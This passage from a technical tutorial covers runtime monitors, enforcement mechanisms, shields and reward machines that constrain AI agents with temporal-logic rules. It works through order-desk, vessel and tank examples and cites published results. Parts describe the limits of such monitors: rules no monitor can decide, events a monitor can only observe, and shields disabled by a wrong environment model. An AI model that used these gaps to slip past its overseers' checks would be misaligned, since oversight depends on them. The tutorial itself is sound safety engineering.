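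For some formulas, the monitor can never reach a verdict. The standard example is G F *p*, which requires *p* to happen infinitely often. Any finite trace can continue with *p* at every step, which satisfies the formula, or without *p* from then on, which violates it. Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace *ugly* if no finite continuation of it is good or bad, so the monitor can stop once the trace is ugly. They call a formula *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes.

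Rule 3 has this problem. After any trace, the rule can still be satisfied, if the agent reports and never sees another flag, or violated, if somebody flags the order and the agent never reports. A monitor for G(*flag* → F *report*) therefore outputs "undecided" at every step of every run. The one-time duty F *report* is easier to monitor because the first report satisfies it.

Such formulas are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues found 97 usable LTL formulas among those behind the 1999 catalogue of specification patterns. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state, and its verdict was always "undecided". *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) treats this as a serious limitation and responds with a "robust" semantics that distinguishes degrees of satisfaction. A simpler remedy is for the monitor to output a number instead of a verdict. Alamdari and colleagues allow outputs such as a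 statistic on how often an event occurs. For rule 3, a useful number would be the age of the oldest unreported flag.

The monitorable formulas include every safety property and every *co-safety* property, which is a rule whose satisfaction always becomes certain after finitely many steps. The strong until is a co-safety property, so a monitor for ¬*ship* U *screen* can confirm compliance. It can also detect a shipment made before screening, but it can't detect that screening will never happen. A few monitorable formulas are neither safety nor co-safety properties. Bauer and colleagues give the example ((*p* ∨ *q*) U *r*) ∨ G *p*. While the formula is undecided, a step with *r* would satisfy it and a step with none of the three propositions would violate it. But an endless run of steps with only *q* violates it without ever producing a verdict.

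The wording of a formula can also delay the verdict, depending on how the monitor works. On infinite sequences, G *p*, G(*p* ∨ X *false*) and G(*p* ∨ F *false*) all mean that *p* always holds. But some monitors report a violation only once the trace contains a complete explanation of it in terms of the formula's own parts. Bauer and colleagues explain that such a monitor catches a missing *p* immediately with the first formula, one step late with the second and never with the third. Their own monitor is based on bad prefixes, so it reports the violation at the earliest possible step for all three. This matters if a language model writes the formulas, because its translations may be correct but roundabout.

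### Why a monitor that can only halt enforces only safety properties

Detecting a violation is less useful than preventing it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a system's steps and stop the system just before a violation. The answer is that it can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three premises:

1. *The mechanism judges each run separately.* It sees the run in front of it and no others, so the rule must be a condition on single runs. This already excludes some security policies. Whether a program leaks a secret value *x* through an output *y*, for example, depends partly on what *y* would have been in other runs.
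2. *If a finite trace breaks the rule, so does every continuation of it.* The mechanism cannot know what the system will do next, and the system might stop at any moment. It therefore can't let a forbidden trace happen in the hope that a later step will put things right. Once it has ruled out the trace, it has ruled out all the continuations too.
3. *The mechanism rejects a forbidden run after finitely many steps.* A mechanism that needed infinitely many steps to reach its decision would never stop anything.

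If a run breaks the rule, some finite beginning of it already breaks the rule (premise 3), and so does every continuation of that beginning (premise 2). That beginning is therefore a bad prefix. Since every violating run has one, the rule is a safety property.

Rule 3 does not satisfy premise 2. A run that ends after "screen, flag" breaks the rule, but the same run would comply if it continued with "report". The mechanism could prevent the violation only by stopping the agent before "flag", which would also prevent the compliant run.

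Schneider illustrates the limits of a halting mechanism with the rule that, once a customer has paid, the seller may take no step other than providing the service. This rule is a safety property that the mechanism can enforce. But the seller can comply by doing nothing, and the mechanism cannot enforce the stronger rule that payment guarantees service.

A mechanism that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, because the stricter rule only excludes more runs. An operator could therefore replace rule 3 with rule 4, which has a deadline and is a safety property. If the deadline is measured in the agent's own steps, the mechanism can enforce rule 4 by stopping the agent before it takes a third step without reporting. That prevents the violation, but the authority still gets no report. A stricter rule can also block acceptable runs, and Schneider notes the extreme case of a policy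 that allows no runs.

The converse of Schneider's result is false, because halting cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The rule has bad prefixes, but time keeps passing after the system halts, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the limit counts execution steps instead of seconds, a mechanism can enforce it by halting the system, provided that the mechanism sees every relevant step and the system cannot tamper with the mechanism's memory.

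### Monitors that suppress or insert actions

One reply to Schneider is to give the monitor more powers. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can terminate a program, suppress one of its actions while letting it continue, or insert actions of their own. At the order desk, such a monitor could suppress a forbidden *ship* and let the agent continue other work. It could also file the report itself if the agent is about to miss the deadline.

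These powers extend enforcement beyond safety properties. For example, to enforce the liveness property that every payment eventually leads to a delivery, a monitor could hold back each payment until the seller delivers and then release both together. The trace visible from outside would then contain no payment without its delivery. This works only if the monitor can postpone the payment without anyone noticing, and it fails if the seller waits for the money first.

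Schneider considered suppression alone, in which a mechanism refuses a forbidden step and lets the system choose another. Such a mechanism can enforce exactly the same rules as before if it may still halt the system as a last resort, but fewer if it may never do so. For example, under Rule 4, when only one step remains before the deadline, the monitor can refuse everything except *report*, but if the agent never proposes a report, refusing is no longer enough.

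In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) object that the theory of edit automata describes which sequences come out of the monitor but leaves unclear how the monitor and the running system interact. They point to a later model by Ligatti and Reddy, in which the monitor receives requests from the system and sends results back. A language-model agent calls tools in much the same way, and it usually reads each result before deciding what to do next. A monitor that suppresses a call therefore has to return something in place of the result, such as an error message. A monitor that files a report has to write its contents, which can only be as good as the information the monitor holds.

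### Events that a monitor can only observe

Basin and colleagues refine Schneider's result by distinguishing two kinds of event. A monitor can prevent a *controllable* event by stopping the system, but it can only detect an *observable* one, such as a clock tick. They require the monitor to stop every run that breaks the rule and no run that complies.

A monitor can enforce some safety properties but not others, even when they have the same time limit. For example, one rule forbids logging in for three time units after a failed login. Another requires a delivery within three time units of a request, unless the system stops in the meantime. Both are safety properties. The monitor can enforce the login rule because it can observe the failure, count the clock ticks and block any login that comes too soon. It can't enforce the delivery rule because a clock tick breaks that rule, and the monitor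 can't block ticks. It could refuse the original request, but that would also block runs in which the delivery would have arrived on time.

Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. The empty trace must comply, a program must be able to decide whether a finite trace can still lead to compliance, and every violation must already be certain at a step that the monitor could have blocked. They also give an algorithm that takes a rule in linear temporal logic and a list of controllable events, and decides whether the rule is enforceable. In the worst case, its memory use grows polynomially with the formula's length, or exponentially if the formula contains clock times.

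Under the third condition, an operator can quickly test a prohibition by checking whether the monitor can block the last event of its shortest bad prefix. For "never B after A", that event is B, so the monitor must be able to block B but only needs to observe A. At the order desk, the monitor can't stop a person from flagging an order, but rule 2 is still enforceable as long as every shipment goes through the monitor. If a warehouse worker can hand over the goods directly, the monitor can only record the violation.

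"Never both" is more demanding, because either event can come last. The hospital from earlier must never publish both the coded diagnoses and the key to the codes. If the agent controls the key but another department controls the diagnoses, the monitor can stop the agent from publishing the key after the diagnoses, but it can't stop the other department from publishing the diagnoses after the key. The hospital would need a monitor over both departments, or a stricter rule that the agent never publishes the key.

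### Choosing between a prohibition and a duty

Rule writers can often choose between forbidding one action and requiring another. A prohibition is the better choice when the aim is that an event never happens and the agent can cause that event only through a tool the monitor controls. The monitor can then guarantee compliance without the agent's cooperation and without predicting what the agent will do.

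A prohibition can't guarantee that anything useful happens. An agent that never ships a flagged order may also never tell anyone about it, and the customer can still try another supplier. If reporting matters, the operator needs to give the agent a duty to report flagged orders, with a deadline in clock time so that a monitor can detect a breach even when the agent is idle.

The operator can also attach the duty to something the agent needs to do anyway, as Schneider's rule for the seller does. Suppose the agent must perform an extra action, *close*, to finish work on an order. The rule

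G(*close* → ¬(¬*report* S *flag*))

forbids closing an order while it has a flag that nobody has reported since. This is a prohibition on an action that the monitor can block, so it is enforceable, and an agent that wants to finish the order has to report first.

The agent can still abandon the order without closing it. To cover that case, the operator can keep the deadline as well and have the monitor alert a person shortly before it passes, while there is still time to file the report.

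## From a formula to an automaton that can block an action

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton, which keeps only the information about the trace that the rule depends on. A monitor that uses the automaton therefore needs much less memory than one that stores the whole trace and rereads it each time the agent proposes an action.

### A finite automaton for one rule

A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) has five components:

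- a finite set *Q* of states
- a finite set Σ of events
- a start state *q*₀
- a transition function δ, which gives the next state δ(*q*, *a*) for every state *q* and event *a*
- a set *F* of accepting states

The automaton starts in *q*₀ and makes one transition per event. It accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state after the last event. At the order desk, Σ contains the five events. If any combination of them could happen at the same step, Σ would have 2⁵ = 32 members, one for each combination.

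The rule "once flagged, never ship unless cleared" can be written as G(*flag* → (¬*ship* W *clear*)). The only fact about the past that matters is whether the order has an open flag, so three states are enough. The automaton starts in *free*, where the order has no open flag. In *held* the order has an open flag, and in *broken* the agent has shipped a held order. The accepting states are *free* and *held*.

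| State | screen | flag | clear | ship | report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | free | held | free | free | free |
| held | held | held | free | **broken** | held |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |

On the trace "screen, flag, clear, ship", the automaton passes through *free*, *held*, *free* and *free*, so the agent has kept the rule. On "screen, flag, report, ship", it passes through *free*, *held*, *held* and *broken*, because reporting the order does not lift the hold.

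The monitor can use the same table to block the shipment. When the agent proposes *ship*, the monitor looks up the next state before the call runs. If that state is *broken*, it blocks the call and stays in *held*.

An automaton's states can also support finer verdicts. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rules that are currently satisfied or violated from rules that are permanently so, depending on which states the automaton can still reach. In the example, *free* and *held* mean "currently satisfied" and *broken* means "permanently violated". The rule "Report every flagged order" needs only two states, *nothing due* and *report due*, and its verdict switches between "currently satisfied" and "currently violated". This is more useful to an operator than a monitor with three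 verdicts, which would always return "undecided" for this rule.

### Rewriting the formula after each step

*Formula progression* does the same job without a table. After each event, a program rewrites the formula into one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. In the rules below, φ′ is the rewritten form of φ.

| Formula | Rewritten form after an event |
|---|---|
| *p* | *true* if *p* just happened, otherwise *false* |
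| ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, φ ∨ ψ | the same connective applied to the rewritten parts |
| X φ or N φ | φ |
| G φ | φ′ ∧ G φ |
| φ W ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ W ψ)) |

Let *R* be the rule G(*flag* → (¬*ship* W *clear*)). On the trace "screen, flag, report, ship", progression works as follows:

1. After *screen*, the condition *flag* is false, so *R* remains unchanged.
2. After *flag*, the remaining formula is (¬*ship* W *clear*) ∧ *R*.
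3. After *report*, it is still (¬*ship* W *clear*) ∧ *R*.
4. After *ship*, the first part becomes *false*, and so does the whole formula.

If *clear* comes third instead of *report*, the first part becomes *true* and only *R* is left, so the shipment is allowed. The three formulas *R*, (¬*ship* W *clear*) ∧ *R* and *false* correspond to the states *free*, *held* and *broken*. As it goes, progression in effect builds only the part of the automaton that the trace visits.

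X and N have the same rewritten form because the rules are for steps that have another step after them. Since the trace might also stop, Winkler and colleagues rewrite the formula a second time at each step, treating that step as the last one. In this second version, X φ becomes *false* and N φ becomes *true*.

The program also has to simplify the result, because a second flag on a held order adds another copy of ¬*ship* W *clear*, and in the worst case a formula doubles in length at every step. Simplification also affects correctness, because the verdicts are right only if the program reduces every formula that is always true to *true* and every contradiction to *false*, as *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) explains.

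Some contradictions are harder to spot. In the earlier conflict between "never ship after a flag" and "eventually ship", the formula contains both F *ship* and G ¬*ship* after a flag. Winkler and colleagues therefore check satisfiability after each rewriting, which finds the conflict as soon as the flag occurs.

### Büchi automata for liveness

A DFA accepts or rejects a trace when the trace ends, but an infinite sequence has no end. A *Büchi automaton*, named after the logician Julius Richard Büchi, accepts an infinite sequence if it passes through accepting states infinitely often.

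The two-state automaton for "report every flagged order" works with this definition if *nothing due* is the accepting state. The automaton accepts "flag, report, flag, report, …" because it returns to *nothing due* infinitely often. It rejects "flag, screen, screen, …" because it stays in *report due* from the first step on. The rule is a liveness property, so no finite part of the second sequence is enough to justify rejecting it. Büchi automata are therefore mainly useful before deployment, when an engineer wants to prove that every possible run of a known system satisfies a liveness property.

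Büchi automata also serve as an intermediate step in building monitors. Bauer and colleagues construct one for the formula and another for its negation, then find the states from which each automaton can no longer accept any continuation. The trace is a bad prefix once every possible run of the formula's automaton has reached such a state.

### How large the automata get

In the usual translation from LTL, each state of the Büchi automaton stands for a set of subformulas that the rest of the sequence must satisfy, so a formula with *n* subformulas can need about 2ⁿ states. The automaton is also generally *nondeterministic*: the same event can lead to several next states. A monitor therefore has to track the set of all states the automaton could be in, and there are up to 2^(2ⁿ) such sets. For *n* = 10, the Büchi automaton could have 1,024 states and the deterministic monitor could have 2¹⁰²⁴,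 or about 10³⁰⁸.

The translation from LTLf to a DFA has the same doubly exponential worst case. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026) note in *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* that the DFA is at most exponential in size for formulas that use only past operators. This is because the monitor only has to store whether each subformula was true at the latest step, which takes one bit per subformula. In the backward form of the example rule, G(*ship* → ¬(¬*clear* S *flag*)), the crucial bit records whether a flag is open. A flag sets it to 1, a clearance sets it to 0, and other events don't change it.

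Single rules of the kinds in the specification catalogue usually need only a few states, but an automaton that combines many rules can need far more. Twenty rules with three states each need 60 states in total if the monitor tracks them separately. A single automaton for all twenty needs a state for every combination, which can mean 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If each rule has one *broken* state, the designer can merge all combinations in which any rule is broken. That leaves at most 2²⁰ + 1 = 1,048,577 states, which is manageable, but each further rule of this kind roughly doubles this limit.

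Separate tracking is enough to detect a violation of any one rule, but only a combined monitor catches conflicts between rules.

Winkler and colleagues compared automata with progression on combined rules. They extracted rules from the event logs of real business processes, joined the rules from each log into one formula and monitored it on traces from that log. Of 3,637 such tasks, the automata finished 2,621 within three minutes and progression finished 3,535. Building the automata took up most of their time, but they were about twice as fast on tasks that both methods finished. A combined method, which starts with progression and switches to the automaton once it is built, finished 3,577. Slow construction may still be worthwhile for an operator with fixed rules and thousands of runs to check, because it happens only once.

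Winkler and colleagues also tested rules about numbers, such as "*x* always rises and at some point equals 2". If *x* jumps from 0 to 3, this rule is permanently violated, but an ordinary automaton does not detect this because it treats "*x* rises" and "*x* equals 2" as unrelated propositions. No algorithm can monitor all such rules. On 36 examples from the literature, progression succeeded on 32, and an automaton method extended to handle numbers succeeded on 19.

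### Monitoring without an automaton

Brunello and colleagues avoid automata for many rules. Their monitor evaluates the formula directly on the trace so far, in time proportional to the trace's length times the formula's length. For a safety property, it reports a violation as soon as the trace makes the formula false.

This works if every bad prefix already contains a full explanation of the violation in terms of the formula's subformulas. Roundabout formulas such as G(*p* ∨ X *false*) do not meet this condition.

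Brunello and colleagues prove that, on finite traces, the condition always holds for formulas that consist of G followed by a formula about the past. The rule G(*ship* → ¬(¬*clear* S *flag*)) has this form, and every safety property that LTL can express can be rewritten in it. The rewriting can make a formula exponentially longer, because some safety properties need a doubly exponential automaton, while a formula in this form needs only an exponential one. People who write a prohibition as a condition on the past from the start avoid this increase.

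### When refusing the last step is too late

All these methods detect a violation once the formula can no longer be satisfied. But the formula may not describe what the agent can physically do.

Suppose an agent that heats a vessel must cool it within three steps. Cooling uses up a full tank of coolant. Filling an empty tank takes five refill steps, which need not be consecutive. If the agent heats the vessel when the tank is empty, it can't cool the vessel until the sixth step after heating, three steps past the deadline.

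A monitor that uses only the rule's automaton would allow the heating, because the trace "heat, cool" satisfies the rule. Two steps later, it would block every action except *cool*, which the agent can't perform. Turning on the heat made the violation unavoidable, so the monitor should block that action.

To find such actions, one first lists every situation the agent can be in. Here a situation consists of the number of refill steps the tank still needs, from 0 to 5, and the number of steps left for cooling, if cooling is due. That gives 6 × 4 = 24 states, plus a failure state for a missed deadline. The computation then works backwards from failure:

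1. With one step left, the agent must cool immediately. The five states with one step left and a tank that isn't full are therefore *doomed*, meaning that every action leads to failure.
2. With two steps left, the agent has time for one refill before cooling. The four states that need at least two refills are doomed, because every action from them leads to a state from round 1 or to failure.
3. With three steps left, the three states that need at least three refills are doomed for the same reason.
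4. If no cooling is due, the agent can always wait, so the computation adds no more states and stops.

| Refill steps needed | No cooling due | 3 steps left | 2 steps left | 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | doomed |
| 2 | safe | safe | doomed | doomed |
| 3, 4 or 5 | safe | doomed | doomed | doomed |

The agent never fails if the monitor refuses every action that leads from a safe state to a doomed one. The monitor refuses *heat* when the tank is empty but allows it once the tank needs only two more refills, because the agent can still refill twice and cool on the last permitted step. A simpler rule, "heat only when the tank is full", would be equally safe but would refuse *heat* in some states where the agent could still cool in time.

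The computation assumes that every refill step succeeds. If any refill could fail, a cautious designer would count a state as doomed whenever unsuccessful refills alone could lead from it to failure. The monitor would then allow heating only with a full tank.

### Shielding

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) turned this computation into a general method for learning agents. They combine the rule's automaton with a model of the environment and treat the result as a game between the agent and the environment. The agent wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The states from which it can win whatever the environment does form the *winning region*, which corresponds to the safe states in the table. A shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent in this region.

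The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace the action only if it is unsafe. The second arrangement also works with an agent that has already been trained. But an agent trained with the shield in this arrangement may keep proposing unsafe actions, because the shield has always replaced them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say the shield must stay in place after training.

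Their main example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 states. The resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and there might be no outflow.

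Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on this tank, on robots in two small grid worlds, on a simulated car and on the Atari game *Seaquest*. Computing the shield took two seconds or less for the tank, the grid worlds and the car. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielding sped up learning in most of the tests but did not affect the score in *Seaquest*.

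The experiments tested the shields under favourable conditions. The grid-world shields used exact models, and the *Seaquest* shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. The experiments therefore show that shields work when the model and labels are correct, but they do not measure how often both would be correct in a laboratory or a company.

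The backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the game, and current methods can handle billions of states, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues. The review adds that liveness properties are harder to shield. A shield can keep a delivery drone from draining its battery before it arrives, but it can't easily tell when to force the drone towards its destination, because the drone might have gone there later on its own.

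### Shields that allow some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to an unavoidable violation, however unlikely that is. If no action is completely safe, it may block almost all of them. Designers can instead set a limit on the probability of failure. In one simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone flew among buildings in gusty wind. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a crash within 20 steps than with a zero-risk shield or no shield.

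Guarantees are harder to obtain with such limits. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) shows that a shield can keep the agent within its limit during both training and use if the probabilities that matter for safety are known. However, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can always guarantee the limit without interfering with some safe policies.

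For example, suppose a fair coin sends the agent to room 1 or room 2, each of which has a safe door and a bad door that always leads to failure. The probability of failure must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the bad door only in room 1 fails half the time, so it is acceptable, and so is one that takes it only in room 2. To allow both policies, the shield would have to allow the bad door in both rooms. But then it would also allow a policy that always takes the bad door and always fails. The shield's decision depends only on the room the agent is in, so it can't take into account what the agent would have done in the other one. Heck and colleagues respond with shields that allow as many policies as they can while keeping the guarantee.

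### Where the model comes from

All these shields need a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their method and argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the environment's state. The model can be coarse, but it must include everything that could happen in the environment. If refilling the coolant tank takes two steps in the model but five in reality, the shield will allow the agent to heat the vessel with an empty tank.

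In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, a wrong model can also disable the shield. If the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won, and the shield permits every action from then on. That makes sense in a proof, because the guarantee applies only when the environment follows the model. In a real system, such an event should stop the agent or alert a person.

One can learn a model from data, but its errors carry over to the shield. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities in three simulated environments from samples. Shields built as if the estimates were exact often missed the required level of safety when samples were few. Shields built for the worst case within a margin of error met it but earned less reward, and with very few samples it was sometimes impossible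 to build one. Each test used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the measured safety levels are rough. Because samples can't show that an event never happens, they also had to know in advance which events were possible, or assume a minimum probability for each, to rule out events they had not sampled.

The model must also record enough of the past. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) give the example of a car one metre from a wall. The car is safe if it is parked, but will crash if it is moving fast. A shield that tracks only the current position can't distinguish the two cases. They prove that the shield must remember one position to enforce a limit on speed, two to enforce a limit on acceleration, and so on.

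Nobody has a complete model of what happens next for an agent that handles emails, customers and websites, but many prohibitions don't need one. The agent at the order desk can always refrain from shipping, so no state except *broken* is doomed, and the three-state automaton is already a complete shield for its rule. A model is needed when the rule requires an action that might turn out to be impossible, as cooling did. If no model is available, the rule's author can add a precondition that a monitor can check, such as "heat only when the tank is full", and accept that the precondition will sometimes block a safe action.

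## Reward machines and the difference between a penalty and a prohibition

A monitor or shield applies a rule while the agent is running, but a designer can also apply it earlier, by training the agent on rewards that depend on the rule. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines for this kind of training in 2018. A reward machine tracks a rule like a monitor's automaton does, but its output penalizes a violation without preventing it.

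### A reward machine for the order desk

A reward machine over a set *P* of atomic propositions has five components:

- a finite set *U* of states
- a start state *u*₀
- a finite set *F* of terminal states, which end the run
- a transition function δᵤ, which gives the next state δᵤ(*u*, σ) for every state *u* and every set σ of propositions that are true at a step
- a reward function δᵣ

In the general definition, δᵣ gives each state *u* a reward function *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), so the reward can also depend on details of the environment, such as the force a robot applies to its joints. In a *simple* reward machine, δᵣ(*u*, σ) is a number.

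An example is the rule "once flagged, never ship unless cleared". If every shipment earns 10 and the designer sets a penalty of 50 for shipping a held order, shipping one yields 10 − 50 = −40. Shipping ends work on the order, so a machine with two ordinary states, *free* and *held*, and one terminal state, *done*, is enough. Each cell gives the next state and the reward.

| State | screen | flag | clear | ship | report |
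|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | free, 0 | held, 0 | free, 0 | done, 10 | free, 0 |
| held | held, 0 | held, 0 | free, 0 | done, **−40** | held, 0 |

On the trace "screen, flag, clear, ship", the machine outputs 0, 0, 0 and 10. On "screen, flag, report, ship", it outputs 0, 0, 0 and −40.

Instead of drawing the machine by hand, a designer can write the rule in LTLf, translate the formula into a finite automaton and attach rewards to the transitions. Toro Icarte and colleagues propose reward machines as a common format, so that one set of training methods works for rules written in many formal languages.

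### Pairing the two states

If the environment's state is just the order form, a penalty for shipping held orders is non-Markovian. The product construction makes it Markovian by treating the pair (*s*, *u*) as the state, where *s* is the environment's state and *u* is the machine's. When the agent takes action *a*, the environment moves to *s′* with its usual probability, and the labelling function *L* and the table determine the machine's next state:

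*p′*((*s′*, *u′*) | (*s*, *u*), *a*) = *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) if *u′* = δᵤ(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)), and 0 otherwise

The reward for this step is δᵣ(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)). Neither expression refers to any earlier step, so the product is an ordinary Markov decision process. The pairs (form, *free*) and (form, *held*) are now different states, and the reward for shipping is 10 in the first and −40 in the second.

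A policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original problem. Rens and Raskin prove this for a close relative of the reward machine and conclude that an agent needs no memory beyond the machine's state to act optimally. The product is larger than the original problem, since 1,000 environment states and two machine states make 2,000 pairs. The agent must also receive the machine's state as an input. Otherwise it could not learn to treat flagged and unflagged orders differently, even with a large penalty.

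### Q-learning with counterfactual experiences

Any reinforcement learning method works on the product. A standard one is *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimates *q*(*s*, *u*, *a*). Each entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking action *a* in the pair (*s*, *u*) and acting optimally afterwards. After a step with reward *r*, the program moves the entry part of the way towards a better estimate:

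*q*(*s*, *u*, *a*) ← *q*(*s*, *u*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *q*(*s′*, *u′*, *a′*) − *q*(*s*, *u*, *a*)]

The maximum is over the next actions *a′* and is omitted if the run has ended. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves.

Ordinary Q-learning updates one entry per step and ignores the fact that the designer knows the machine's table. Toro Icarte and colleagues use that knowledge to learn more from each step, in a method they call *counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM):

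1. The agent takes action *a* in environment state *s* and reaches *s′*.
2. The labelling function determines which propositions are true at this step.
3. For every machine state in *U*, including those the machine is not in, the program looks up what the reward and the next machine state would have been.
4. The program updates the table once for each of these experiences.
5. The agent continues from *s′* and the machine's actual next state.

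Suppose α = 0.5, all estimates start at 0, and the agent ships an unflagged order. The real experience raises *q*(form, *free*, *ship*) from 0 to 5. The counterfactual one lowers *q*(form, *held*, *ship*) from 0 to −20. The agent has not shipped a held order, but it has begun to learn not to. This matters if violations during training would do real damage.

The inference is valid only if the environment responds to the action the same way in both cases. If the warehouse treats flagged orders differently, the environment's state has to include that difference. Under this condition, CRM with a Q-learning table converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

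Toro Icarte and colleagues tested two other uses of the machine's structure. A hierarchical method learns a separate policy for each move from one machine state to another and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. *Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards to guide the agent without changing which policies are optimal.

### The original experiments and later machines

All the original experiments were simulations. In a small grid-shaped office, the agent had to deliver coffee or mail, or patrol four locations, without stepping on decorations. A second grid, modeled on the game *Minecraft*, had ten tasks, such as collecting wood and iron and then building a bridge. In a third environment, a ball had to touch other moving balls in a given colour order. In the fourth, the agent controlled the six joints of a running robot called HalfCheetah. The baseline was a standard learning method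 applied to the product, so its input also included the machine's state.

CRM and the hierarchical method beat the baseline in every experiment. The hierarchical method usually learned faster at first but settled on worse policies, because each of its parts learns to reach the next machine state as quickly as possible, regardless of what comes afterwards. When HalfCheetah had to run back and forth between two points, CRM completed nine laps on average and the hierarchical method about six. The baseline was no better than random behaviour even after 30 million steps. On another task, reaching a distant point through a chain of checkpoints, the hierarchical method did best and CRM was unreliable. Because of its extra updates, CRM took 49 minutes to learn all ten *Minecraft* tasks, while the baseline took 1.3 minutes.

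These experiments measured how fast agents learn, not how reliably they obey a prohibition. They also relied on the assumption that the labelling function never makes a mistake, which Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They add that it is unclear which state the machine should move to when a detector may be wrong.

Later work relaxed other assumptions. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021) makes the reward machine's transitions random. In its example, the office coffee machine has a 10% chance of being faulty, and delivering coffee from a faulty machine earns nothing. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) infers a reward machine from observed rewards without a given set of propositions or a labelling function.

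In a *stochastic reward machine*, each transition outputs a probability distribution, from which the program draws the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025; shorter version 2022) presents a way to learn such machines. In one of its two test environments, a mine, the agent must find equipment, then ore, then a market with fluctuating prices. An earlier learning method looks for a machine that reproduces every reward exactly, so it treats random price changes as part of the task and infers ever larger machines. Corazza and colleagues instead look for the smallest machine whose average outputs lie within a known margin of all observed rewards. If a new run contradicts the machine, their program first tries to adjust the outputs and searches for a new structure only if that fails. Their method learned an optimal policy in both environments,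 while the earlier method timed out in both. Their method requires the noise to be small enough that it doesn't hide the difference between two rewards.

### What reward machines and LTL can each express

A reward machine can base a reward on any property of the history that a finite automaton can recognise, including some that LTL cannot express, such as whether the number of steps so far is even. Neither formalism can keep an unlimited count.

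Rewards can also grade outcomes, whereas a trace either satisfies a formula or does not. With a formula, the usual goal is to maximise the probability of satisfying it. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces a single trace, so this probability is 0 or 1. One formula can therefore sort such policies into at most two ranks, while rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can sort them into three.

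LTL has an advantage over infinite traces. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that LTL can express some rankings of policies that reward machines with discounting cannot. Under discounted rewards, a small change in a policy changes its value only slightly, but the probability of satisfying a formula can jump. Suppose an agent breaks a "never B" rule with probability 0.001 at every step, forever. It will break the rule eventually, so its probability of satisfying the formula is 0, while an agent that never does B scores 1. If the first violation costs 50 and γ = 0.9, the expected discounted penalty is

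50 × 0.001 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.999) ≈ 0.5

and it shrinks towards 0 as the probability of a violation falls. By this measure, the two agents are almost equally good.

Rewards without discounting also fail to capture some liveness properties. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that no machine that scores a run by its long-run average reward can capture G F *report* in every environment if its rewards depend only on the propositions. Suppose one policy has a 99% chance of reporting at every step and a 1% chance of never reporting, while another is certain to report once every 1,000 steps. The second policy is better under the formula because it satisfies it with probability 1. But under a machine that gives a reward of 1 per report, the first policy scores higher, with an expected average reward of 0.99 compared with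 0.001. For any other such machine, one can construct a similar case by making the second policy's reports rare enough.

### What no Markov reward can express

A reward that depends only on the current step can express fewer tasks. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward function that captures them. They also give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

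*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains a counterexample with two states, where the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states. For example, an agent might visit two offices on its rounds and have to file a form at exactly one of them. If a Markov reward made both acceptable policies optimal, filing and not filing would each be optimal at each office, so filing twice and not filing at all would be optimal too. A reward machine can avoid this with one bit of memory that records whether the agent has already filed the form.

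The other counterexample can't be fixed this way. Two policies take the same action in the first state, so neither ever reaches the second, and they differ only in what they would do there. Since they produce the same traces, neither a reward nor an LTL formula can rank one above the other. Similarly, if an agent never encounters a flagged order during training, its rewards carry no information about whether it would ship one.

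### A penalty is a price

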